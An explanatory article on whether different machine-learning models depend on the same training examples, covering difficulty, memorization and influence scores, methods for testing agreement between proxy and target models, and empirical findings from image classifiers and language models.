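# Do Different AI Models Depend on the Same Training Examples?

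## What it means for a training example to shape a model

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and a language model learns from long stretches of text. Some examples affect the model more than others. A model learns some almost at once and still gets others wrong late in training. It can reproduce certain passages word for word while retaining no specific details of most others, and a few examples noticeably change what the finished model does. Researchers have devised many scores that rank examples by these differences. Engineers use the rankings to discard redundant data, find labelling mistakes, check for leaks of private text, and trace a model's behaviour to the examples that produced it.

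Each score is computed from a particular model, and computing it can take a lot of computation. So a team will often score its data with a small or openly available model (a proxy model) and use the ranking for a different one (the target model), perhaps because the target is too big to score, belongs to somebody else, or does not exist yet. This works only if the two models would rank the examples alike, which is not guaranteed. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that the value of a training example depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the data, so the same example may matter more to one kind of model than to another.

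### Training in brief

Suppose a team has 1,000 photographs, each labeled "cat" or "dog", and wants a program that labels new ones. The program is a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before, using adjustable numbers called parameters. For every photograph, the network outputs a probability for each label. The loss measures how wrong that output is. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

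Training means lowering the average loss. The training program takes a small batch of pictures and computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly. It shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch, going through the whole dataset many times. Language models train in much the same way, but the label is the next piece of text.

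The architecture is the design of the network. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across an image. A transformer, the usual design for language models, lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. The seed fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models and scores. Architecture and training procedure together give a model its inductive bias, which is its tendency, independent of the data, to learn some patterns more easily than others.

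A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model reads and predicts. One tokenizer may keep "sphynx" whole while another splits it into three tokens. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design, a tokenizer and much of their training data, usually in several sizes. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the clearest example. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists Pythia sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that the developers kept the composition of the data and the training settings fixed as size grew. Models that share a brand name may not belong to one family. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) lists a different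 training corpus for each of OLMo 1, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, so it is safer to treat them as three families.

Four of the 1,000 photographs will serve as examples. The first shows a tabby cat on a sofa, mislabelled "dog". The second, correctly labelled, shows the only hairless sphynx cat in the set. The third shows a dog in a pumpkin costume and appears twenty times because of an error in the download script. The fourth shows a golden retriever on a lawn, much like two hundred other photographs in the set.

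### Difficulty

A difficulty score measures how late, how unstably or with how much error a model learns an example. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compares several such scores. The simplest is mean loss over training, which is the average of an example's loss recorded at intervals during the run. An example that the model gets right only at the end has a higher mean loss than one it gets right early, even if both finish with a loss close to zero.

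Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count forgetting events instead. A forgetting event occurs when the network labels an example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. If the network labels the sphynx wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right over eight checks, the sphynx has two forgetting events. Checking every picture after every update would take too much computation, so they check a picture only when it appears in a training batch, which gives a lower bound on the true count. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. An example that the network never learns has no forgetting events under this definition, but they rank it as if it had been forgotten infinitely often.

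Both of those scores follow the course of training. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduces prediction depth, which is computed from the finished network. After each layer, one finds the 30 training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the picture in question and takes a vote of their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which that vote, and every later one, matches the network's final answer, whether or not that answer is the true label. The retriever's nearest neighbours are retrievers from the start, so its depth is zero or close to it. The mislabelled tabby's neighbours are correctly labelled cats through most of the network. If training has forced the network to answer "dog" for it, the vote changes to "dog" only in the last layers.

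These numbers all depend on more than the picture. Kwok and colleagues stress that difficulty has no independent definition, because the scores vary with the rest of the training data, the model's inductive bias and the training algorithm.

### Memorization

A model has memorized an example, in the sense that matters here, when it gets the example right or reproduces it because the example was in the training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turn the "because" into a subtraction:

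memorization of *i* = Pr(correct label for *i*, training with *i*) − Pr(correct label for *i*, training without *i*)

An answer is "correct" here if it matches the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training. If 90% of the networks that train on the mislabelled tabby answer "dog", and only 3% of those that train on just the other 999 pictures do, the tabby's score is 0.87. Networks label the retriever correctly whether or not they train on it, so its score is zero.

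Estimating the second probability with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs for every example, so a dataset of 50,000 pictures at σ = 0.1 would need about five million runs. To avoid this, Feldman and Zhang train a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and use the same networks for every picture. For any picture, some of the networks trained on it and the rest did not, and the difference in accuracy between those two groups estimates the score. Strictly, this method estimates a slightly different quantity, the average memorization on a random subset of the data.

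Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, apply the same subtraction to text, using the share of tokens the model predicts correctly in place of the correct label. They needed 400 small models for each dataset. Training a large language model that many times is impractical, so most work on large models uses a test that needs only the finished model and some of its training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give the model a prefix from the training data and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. The passage counts as extractable if the output exactly matches the original continuation, which was 50 tokens long in their experiments. In their shorter example, the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the sentence is extractable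 if the model completes "My phone number is" with that number.

The exact-continuation test drops the comparison with a model that never had the passage, so it can count predictable text as memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by". A model that never saw the sentence may well complete it with "John Doe", because the name is a common placeholder. By that paper's criterion, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier tests counted as memorized were predictable in this way. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) restores a comparison without retraining. It measures the probability the model assigns to comparable text that it certainly never trained on, and accepts a claim of memorization only if the training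 passage clears a threshold set from that baseline. Such a check matters most for short continuations. Without it, two models that complete the same predictable sentences would seem to have memorized the same examples when neither had memorized anything.

The two definitions give different results for repeated text. A model may well reproduce exactly a paragraph that appears twenty times in its training text, yet the paragraph's subtraction score is about zero because removing one copy leaves nineteen. Zhang and colleagues found that the subtraction score fell as near-copies became more numerous, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that extraction became more likely with repetition. Anyone comparing the memorized examples of two models has to know which test produced each list.

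### Influence

Difficulty and memorization concern how the model does on the example itself. Influence concerns what the example does to the model's behaviour somewhere else, so it has no value until one names the behaviour. The leave-one-out definition is again a subtraction:

influence of *i* on behaviour *B* = *B* after training with *i* − *B* after training without *i*

*B* might be accuracy on a test set or the probability of the correct label for one photograph. If that photograph is *i* itself, the formula gives the memorization score, which is why Feldman and Zhang also call memorization self-influence.

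Leave-one-out retraining runs into the same arithmetic as before. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought in an approximation from statistics that needs no retraining at all. Instead of deleting an example *z*, imagine giving its loss a tiny amount ε of extra weight and asking how the best parameters would shift. Calculus gives the rate of that shift for small ε. Deletion amounts to ε = −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, so one multiplies the rate by −1/*n*, and then works out what such a shift would do to the loss on a test example *t*. The result is:

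change in loss on *t* if *z* goes ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the loss, and ∇L(*z*) is its gradient on the training example *z*, a list of numbers that shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes. ∇L(*t*) is the same for the test example *t*, and the superscript T means that the two lists are combined into a single number. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move with little increase in the loss on the other training examples. A positive result means that the loss on *t* would rise without *z*, so *z* was helping the model predict *t*.

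The formula is hard to compute for large models because the Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing only its product with particular vectors. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the unique lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is reasonable for simple linear models but false for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that for neural networks the estimates often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. The estimates come much closer to the effect of removing the example from an already trained network while keeping the network's predictions near their current values. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods as needing little compute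 but being unreliable, or being accurate but needing thousands of training runs. So when influence estimates differ between two models, the difference may come from the estimation method rather than the models.

### Four photographs, three rankings

The invented figures below give all the scores for each of the four pictures. Prediction depth runs from 0 (the input) to 10 (the output), and influence is the change in the probability that one new photograph is labeled correctly.

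| Picture | Mean loss | Forgetting events | Prediction depth | Memorization | Influence on a new sphynx photo | Influence on a new photo of the tabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby labelled "dog" | 2.6 | 9 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Only sphynx | 1.1 | 2 | 8 | 0.62 | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| Pumpkin dog, one of 20 copies | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Typical retriever | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

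The mislabelled tabby has the highest difficulty and memorization scores, but it has no effect on how the model classifies sphynxes, and it makes the model worse at classifying a new picture of the same tabby. The sphynx ranks second on the first four scores but has by far the most influence on how the model classifies other sphynxes, which would matter to a vet who treats them. A team that pruned "the hardest examples" to remove labelling mistakes could easily discard the sphynx along with the tabby.

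High difficulty doesn't guarantee high memorization either. If the team had stopped training before the network learned the tabby's wrong label, the picture would still rank highest in the difficulty column. But its memorization would be near zero, because networks trained on it would fail to predict that label about as often as networks that weren't. Zhang and colleagues report this pattern for the hardest texts in their data.

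The pumpkin dog has twenty copies among its 30 nearest neighbours, so its neighbours vote for the correct label at the first layer and it looks easy. Every copy's leave-one-out score is zero, yet if the team deleted all twenty, the network might well start labelling costumed dogs as cats. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) shows the effect on a toy set of eight points in clusters of three, two, two and one, where only the point with no companion gets a leave-one-out value above zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same for any dataset made up of groups in which a single member is enough to cover the group. One remedy is the Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou took from game theory. It averages an example's contribution over smaller and larger subsets of the data, including those where its copies are missing, and in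 the toy set it splits a cluster's value equally among the members. Each pumpkin dog would then get a twentieth of the credit, which is fairer but still of little help in predicting what happens when all of them are deleted.

"The examples that matter" can therefore mean different things, even for one model. Two models could have difficulty with nearly the same pictures, yet there could be very little overlap in which pictures influence a given prediction.

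### Reasons to expect agreement, and reasons not to

Some of what makes an example stand out lies in the data, so two models trained on the same data share it. Whatever the architecture, the set contains only one sphynx, and the model trains on the pumpkin dog twenty times as often. If duplication is a main cause of agreement about memorized text, agreement should be strong among heavily repeated passages and weaker once the copies are removed. Label errors should similarly lead models to agree about difficulty. Nothing else in the data supports calling a tabby a dog, so that picture should be hard for any competent model, and models should agree best about the hardest examples. Every successful model also has to learn certain regularities, such as the look of a retriever, and these should make the same pictures easy for all of them. Agreement would then be most in doubt in the middle of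 the difficulty ranking.

Baldock and colleagues, however, did not expect perfect agreement on prediction depth, because models differ in inductive bias. If they are right, two convolutional networks should agree with each other more than either does with a plain network that has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels. Different tokenizers also complicate comparisons between language models, because a 50-token continuation covers different stretches of text under different tokenizers, and the loss per token changes too. Carlini and colleagues left a 20-billion-parameter relative of their models out of the study partly for this reason.

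A model's capacity could affect which examples it memorizes in two ways. A larger model might memorize everything a smaller one does and more, so a list of the examples the smaller model memorized would be correct for the larger one but incomplete. Or the larger model might learn general rules that cover some of the examples the smaller one had to memorize, so the list would include examples the larger model didn't need to memorize.

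How much an example changes a model may depend as much on what the model has already learned as on its size. The sphynx picture is unique and valuable to a network that starts from random parameters, but it adds little to one that has already trained on a large part of the web's photographs, including other sphynxes. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3 family trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times Pythia's total. A passage that teaches a Pythia model something new may therefore repeat what a Qwen model of the same size has already learned.

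From the formulas alone, one would expect influence to transfer least well between models. It is calculated from gradients and the Hessian, which depend on each model's parameters, whereas the number of copies of a passage is the same for every model trained on the corpus.

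## How to test whether two models rank examples alike

Suppose a team has scored a million passages of text with a small model, A, and wants to use the ranking for another model, B. The direct check is to score the same passages with B and compare the two lists. The hard part is reading the result. A second run of A with a new seed would not reproduce the first list either, and two unrelated lists would still share a few top entries by luck. An agreement figure means little until the team knows both of those baselines. The test therefore has six steps:

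1. Fix the dataset and cut it into the same pieces for both models.
2. Train each model several times on it with different seeds, and score every piece in every run by the same method.
3. Compute the agreement between runs of A, and between runs of B. This is the same-model ceiling.
4. Compute the agreement between runs of A and runs of B with the same measure.
5. Compare that figure with the ceiling and with what chance alone would produce.
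6. Retrain B with and without the examples that A's scores select, and see whether B changes as predicted.

A team that had enough compute to do all this for a very large B would have little need for A's scores. In practice, a team will run the test on a sample of the data or on smaller versions of both models, and accept the risk that agreement changes with model size.

### Correlation and overlap

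Rank correlation replaces every score with its position in the list, so it doesn't matter if one model's losses run higher than the other's. With *n* examples and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 · Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an example's two positions. If A orders four photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and B swaps the first two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The whole list contributes to the figure, including the hundreds of thousands of passages in the middle that the team will never act on.

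Top-k overlap is the share of A's *k* highest-scored examples that are also among B's *k* highest, so it covers only the end of the list that matters. Jaccard similarity divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. For two sets of equal size, it carries the same information as top-k overlap but gives partial overlap a lower value. For example, sets that share half their members have a Jaccard similarity of one third.

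Jaccard similarity can mislead when the sets differ in size. If model A memorizes 1,000 passages and model B memorizes the same 1,000 plus 4,000 more, their Jaccard similarity is 0.2, even though B memorized every passage A did. It is safer to report the overlap as a share of each set, which here is 100% of A's and 20% of B's.

### The same-model ceiling and the correction for noise

An example's score in any one run has a part that is stable for that model and a part that comes from the seed. The seed's part is unrelated to the other model's scores, so it pulls the correlation between models towards zero. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that collecting more observations does not fix this. Scoring ten million passages instead of one million would only give a more precise estimate of the same correlation, which is too low. Averaging each example's score over more seeds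 would help, because it shrinks the seed's part.

The correlation between two runs of one model shows how much of the score is stable. Statisticians call it the reliability. If the noise in the two models is independent,

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If runs of A correlate with runs of B at 0.5, and two runs of the same model correlate at 0.8, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.625. Noise explains some of the disagreement, but the models still differ a good deal. If two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1, and there would be no evidence that the models differ.

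The 0.625 is the right figure for deciding whether the two models differ, because it estimates how well their scores would match if each model's scores were averaged over infinitely many runs. But a team that has scores from one run of A and will train B once should expect 0.5.

Averaging over seeds closes most of the gap. If one run has a reliability of 0.8, the average of five runs has a reliability of 5 × 0.8 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 0.95. Two such averages, one from each model, would correlate at about 0.60. Kwok and colleagues found that average scores predict other averages better than they predict single runs, so a comparison of five-run averages needs a ceiling that also comes from five-run averages.

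Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting any corrected figure above 1 as 1.0, and warns that corrected and uncorrected figures are not directly comparable and that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement. The correction also assumes that the noise is independent. If A and B train on the data in the same order, their noise may move together, and the corrected figure will then be too high, so each run should have its own seed.

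Strictly, the formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the scores, not the correlation of their ranks. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) address the same problem in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* by converting between the two correlations. For normally distributed scores with an ordinary correlation *r*, the rank correlation is (6/π) · arcsin(*r*/2). The two correlations differed by at most about 0.02 across their 220 settings. If the team converts 0.5 and 0.8 to ordinary correlations, applies the correction and converts back, it gets 0.62 instead of 0.625, so applying the formula directly to rank correlations makes little difference when scores are roughly normal.

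### Agreement at the top of the list

Two models' scores can correlate fairly well even when their highest-scored examples overlap very little. The table gives the expected top-k overlap for two normally distributed scores.

| Share of examples selected | By chance | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 32% | 56% | 69% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 13% | 38% | 54% |
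| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 44% |

To reach the top 0.1%, an example must score at least 3.09 standard deviations above the average. At a correlation of 0.5, an example that just reaches that threshold on A will on average score only 1.55 standard deviations above the average on B, so it is unlikely to reach B's top 0.1% as well.

In the invented case above, A's and B's top 1,000 passages out of a million would have about 54 in common. Chance would produce one, and two runs of the same model would share about 260. A's list would be nearly useless for choosing which passages to delete from B's training data. The table is only a guide, because real scores often have longer tails than the normal curve. A few thousand mislabelled or heavily repeated examples that stand out for every model would raise the overlap.

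Small top-k sets are also unstable. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares 75 feature weights estimated from different samples of prompts. The full sets of weights stayed similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical direction). But the Jaccard similarity of the five largest weights ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, so some pairs of samples shared two of the five and others shared four.

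With memorized examples there is often no ranking, only two sets of different sizes. If the models choose independently,

expected number shared by chance = dataset size × A's memorization rate × B's memorization rate

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) give realistic rates in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a million examples of web text. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters reproduced 0.17% of the examples exactly, and an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters reproduced 0.40%. By chance, the two models would share 1,000,000 × 0.0017 × 0.0040, or about seven, of these examples. A count of 700 would be strong evidence of agreement. They report no overlap between model families, which is below the number expected by chance.

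Two models can exceed this baseline without agreeing on particular passages, because memorization isn't random. Borkar and colleagues found that the examples their models memorized compress unusually well. If each model's memorized examples were an independent random draw from the 50,000 most compressible examples, the two models would share about 1,700 × 4,000 / 50,000 = 136, far more than seven, only because both memorize compressible text. A test for agreement on particular passages should compute the chance figure separately within bands of similar text and add up the results.

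### Influence over many possible runs

Seed noise makes influence harder to define as well as to measure. The leave-one-out formula treats a dataset as if it determined a single model, whatever the seed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose using the probability distribution of models across all possible training runs on a dataset. An example's influence is then the change in that distribution when the example is removed.

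The team can measure such a change by the shift in average behaviour (the mean influence), the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The most influential example can depend on the measure. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, and the neighbour was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. Two models' rankings could match on one measure and differ on another, so the team has to choose a measure before comparing them.

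If two runs share a seed and differ only in one missing example, the difference between their results can still reflect more than that example's direct effect. Removing an example can change which batch every later example falls into, and training is chaotic enough for such small changes to lead to quite different parameters.

Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates matched leave-one-out retraining poorly, but the same reasoning suggests a more hopeful interpretation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very slightly, and that the scatter between seeds hides the shift. When they averaged over many seeds, the predicted and actual effects correlated clearly. The demonstration was small, and verifying the influence of a single example still takes a lot of compute, but the result means that near-zero agreement in a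 single pair of runs is weak evidence that two models differ.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained an image transformer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, and removed the 5,000 whose absence should reduce the error most. Accuracy was better on average when they chose the 5,000 by influence averaged over ten seeds than when they chose a separate 5,000 for each seed from that seed's own scores.

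### The retraining test

Agreement between lists is indirect evidence. The team usually wants to know whether acting on A's scores will have the intended effect on B, and it has to train B to find out.

In the simplest version, the team trains B on all the data, without the 1,000 examples A scored highest, and without 1,000 random examples, using several seeds for each condition. If it has enough compute for a fourth condition, it also trains B without B's own top 1,000. If removing A's selection changes B about as much as removing B's own, the scores have transferred for this purpose, even if the two lists have little in common. Different lists can have similar effects because some examples are interchangeable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) notes that small changes in estimation can reorder partly redundant training examples. Two models may therefore rank different members of the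 same cluster highest.

A more thorough version, and the usual one for influence scores, is the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and retrains the model on each. The sum of the influence scores in a subset is used to predict the retrained model's output on a test example. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation, across subsets, between these predictions and the actual outputs. To test transfer from model A to model B, the experimenter makes the predictions from A's influence scores and retrains B. Repeating the calculation with B's own influence scores gives a ceiling, which may be low. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Vary and colleagues got only 0.464 using GPT-2's own influence scores, from a good method that averaged over ten models.

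Seed noise lowers this correlation too. Let λ be the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With *R* retrainings per subset,

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Vary and colleagues measured a λ of 3.43 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At that level of noise, perfect predictions would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. λ was much lower for two language models they fine-tuned (0.19 and 0.39), probably because those runs all started from the same pretrained parameters.

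With a fixed number of retrainings, running more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets to correlate over. Vary and colleagues avoid most of this trade-off by estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correcting for it. They reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. This is useful for a transfer test, which requires retraining the target model, usually the one that takes more compute to train.

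### How a test can mislead

The most common shortcut is to use one seed per model. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) shows the risk in a study of models trained by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. It measures how well an attribution score separates two groups of those attempts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One draw of generated text gave 0.624, which counted as a success. A fresh draw from the same trained model gave 0.526, with an error interval that included 0.5. Error bars from within a single run understate this kind of uncertainty. A team that compared one such run of model A with one of model B could report agreement or disagreement by luck.

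If the minimum length for a match is too low, two models can appear to have memorized the same passages when they have not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measures how much of a book a model has memorized by counting every run of five or more words that its outputs share with the book, excluding phrases already in the prompt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" may match by coincidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also pools 100 outputs for every excerpt, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Cooper accepts that some of its matches, hundreds of words long, are genuine. Running the test on a book that neither model was trained on, as a negative control, would show how much of the apparent agreement between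 two models comes from stock phrases.

A strict threshold can make two models seem to disagree when their outputs are nearly the same. Under the exact 50-token test, a passage doesn't count as memorized if the model gets even one token wrong. Borkar and colleagues found about 1,700 exact matches for their Pythia model and a further 1,104 near matches. If another model reproduced those 1,104 exactly, the two models would differ on all of them under this test, though each difference might be only a token or two. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds helps, as does comparing the probability each model gives the passage, which requires no threshold.

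Two models with different tokenizers can rank passages differently by loss per token even when their total losses match. Suppose that A and B each have a total loss of 24 on one passage and 21 on another with the same number of characters. A's tokenizer splits each passage into 12 tokens, so its losses per token are 2.0 and 1.75. B's splits the first into 16 tokens and the second into 12, so its losses per token are 1.5 and 1.75, and the two models rank the passages in opposite orders. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. For an extraction test, the prompt and the continuation should begin and end at the same words for both models, even if the token counts differ.

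Differences in training data can look like differences in architecture. Pythia and Qwen 3, for example, differ in architecture, tokenizer and pretraining text. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same new text, but this equalizes only the last stage of training. To isolate the effect of architecture, one has to train both architectures from scratch on the same data. Training one architecture on two different datasets then shows how large the effect of data is by comparison.

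The evaluation data needs the same care. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies rankings of input features, not of training examples, but the lesson applies to both. When every seed had its own split of the data, 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order, compared with 23% when the data was fixed, so over a third of the apparent instability came from the data.

*From Behavior to Provenance* points out that two influence methods may each give reproducible results and still disagree about which examples matter. Comparing model A's scores under one method with model B's under another would mix that disagreement with any difference between the models.

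Finally, a high correlation over a whole dataset does not imply agreement on single examples. Suppose half the passages are tidy encyclopedia text and half are garbled forum posts. Both models rank every forum post as harder than every encyclopedia passage, but their rankings within each half are unrelated. The rank correlation over the full dataset is still 0.75. A's scores would not help a team find the hardest forum posts for B, and the team would discover this only by computing the correlation within each half.

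Kwok and colleagues compare architectures one example at a time, using a method from genetics that tests hundreds of thousands of DNA variants individually for a link with a disease. They run each architecture many times and test whether an example's average score differs between two architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. With 50,000 examples, a 1% significance level would produce about 500 false positives, so they use a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. They use at least 20 runs of each architecture. With three or four runs, seed noise would hide all but the largest differences, and an example that showed no significant difference could still be much harder for one model than for the other.

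## Agreement on which examples are difficult

Most tests of agreement on difficulty have used image classifiers, because a research group can train one dozens of times. In those tests, the easiest and hardest images are broadly the same for networks of different designs. The difficulty ranking of the images in between differs much more, and some images are reliably harder for one design than for another. There is far less evidence on language models.

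### A shared learning order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained several convolutional networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network), 22 of AlexNet (an older and weaker design) and 6 of DenseNet. At intervals during training, they recorded which images each copy labelled correctly. An image's accessibility score is the share of copies that label it correctly, averaged over those checks, so an image that every copy learns early scores close to 1.

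For most images, nearly every copy was wrong up to some point in training and right soon after. If the copies had learned independently, about half of them would have been right on most images when accuracy was 50%. Accessibility scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The scores are averages over several copies, so seed noise has little effect on them, and the drop from 0.99 to 0.87 is a real difference between designs.

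The networks learned at different speeds, and AlexNet ended with an error rate of 45%, against 24% for ResNet-50. When Hacohen and colleagues compared the two at moments of equal accuracy, both had learned mostly the same images. After AlexNet stopped improving, ResNet-50 learned the rest of the images AlexNet had learned, then new ones. So nearly all the images that are easy for a weak network are also easy for a stronger one. The stronger network can also learn many images that the weak one never does, and a weak proxy cannot rank these by difficulty.

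The order in which examples are learned depends on the model as well as the photographs. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with that of a convolutional network. Even copies of the same network learned examples in different orders on artificial images of coloured stripes and on points drawn from two overlapping clouds. The same happened with real photographs after Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a network could only memorize them. A shared order seems to need regularities that networks can find, so agreement is probably lower on a dataset full of arbitrary labels.

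Baldock and colleagues reached a similar result with prediction depth, the layer at which a network's answer settles. They trained 250 networks for each combination of three designs and four image datasets. Depths were consistent between seeds, and more consistent between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG-16 and a fully connected network. Baldock and colleagues attributed this difference to inductive bias. But the fully connected network was also much less accurate, at 59% on CIFAR-10 against 83% for each of the others, which may explain some of the disagreement.

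### Very easy and very hard images raise the figures

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) argued in *Trivial or impossible* that agreement looks high mainly because many images are too easy or too hard for models to differ on. They tested models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which the models had not trained on, so the results are only indirect evidence about training examples. They measured error consistency, which is how much two models agree on which images they get right, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies. It is 0 at chance and 1 for complete agreement. Two models that are each right on 70% of images would agree on 58% of them by chance, and an error consistency of 0.7 would mean they agree on about 87%.

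The first comparison covered 13 networks, most of them versions of ResNet-18 that differed in one respect, such as the seed, the learning rate or the order of the data. Error consistency was about 0.7 whatever the difference. Changing the architecture had no more effect than random variation in the hardware. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If the networks had the same accuracy but made independent errors, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the images.

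A second set of 11 models was much more varied. It included a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images and their captions. Of the images, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning that at least 10 of the 11 models got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at least 10 got them wrong. Labelling mistakes explained only a small share of the impossible images. When Meding and colleagues removed both groups and compared the models on the rest, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero.

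The method itself causes part of that fall. With only two models, deleting every image on which they agreed would leave only disagreements. The effect is milder with 11 or 13 models, and Meding and colleagues point out that any two of them could still have agreed on the remaining images. A cleaner test would choose the images with one set of models and measure agreement in another. Even so, the result fits the expectation that models agree most on the easiest and hardest images. Two models can show high agreement over a whole dataset by agreeing on the obvious cases.

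People can recognize some of those cases too. Volunteers shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the easier one 81% of the time. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that the trivial-or-impossible measure also correlates with how consistently different vision models represent an image internally.

### Difficulty depends on the rest of the data

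If a photograph is hard for every network, the difficulty may lie in the photograph itself. To test this, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times, stopped each run when it reached 50% accuracy on the training images, and counted how many runs misclassified each image. If errors had been independent across runs, about 5,000 of the 1.28 million images would have been misclassified in all eight. The actual number was 248,551, and another 252,186 were classified correctly every time.

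They then trained AlexNet on the full dataset. It too was quicker to learn the images that every ResNet-50 run had got right than those that every run had got wrong. This comparison covers only the two extremes, but it shows that the easiest and hardest images for one design are also relatively easy and hard for another.

Chatterjee and Zielinski next trained AlexNet on one image at a time, using 500 of the easiest images and 500 of the hardest, and counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.05. The hard images took 40.76 steps on average and the easy ones 43.12, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that an image is hard only in relation to the other images in the training set.

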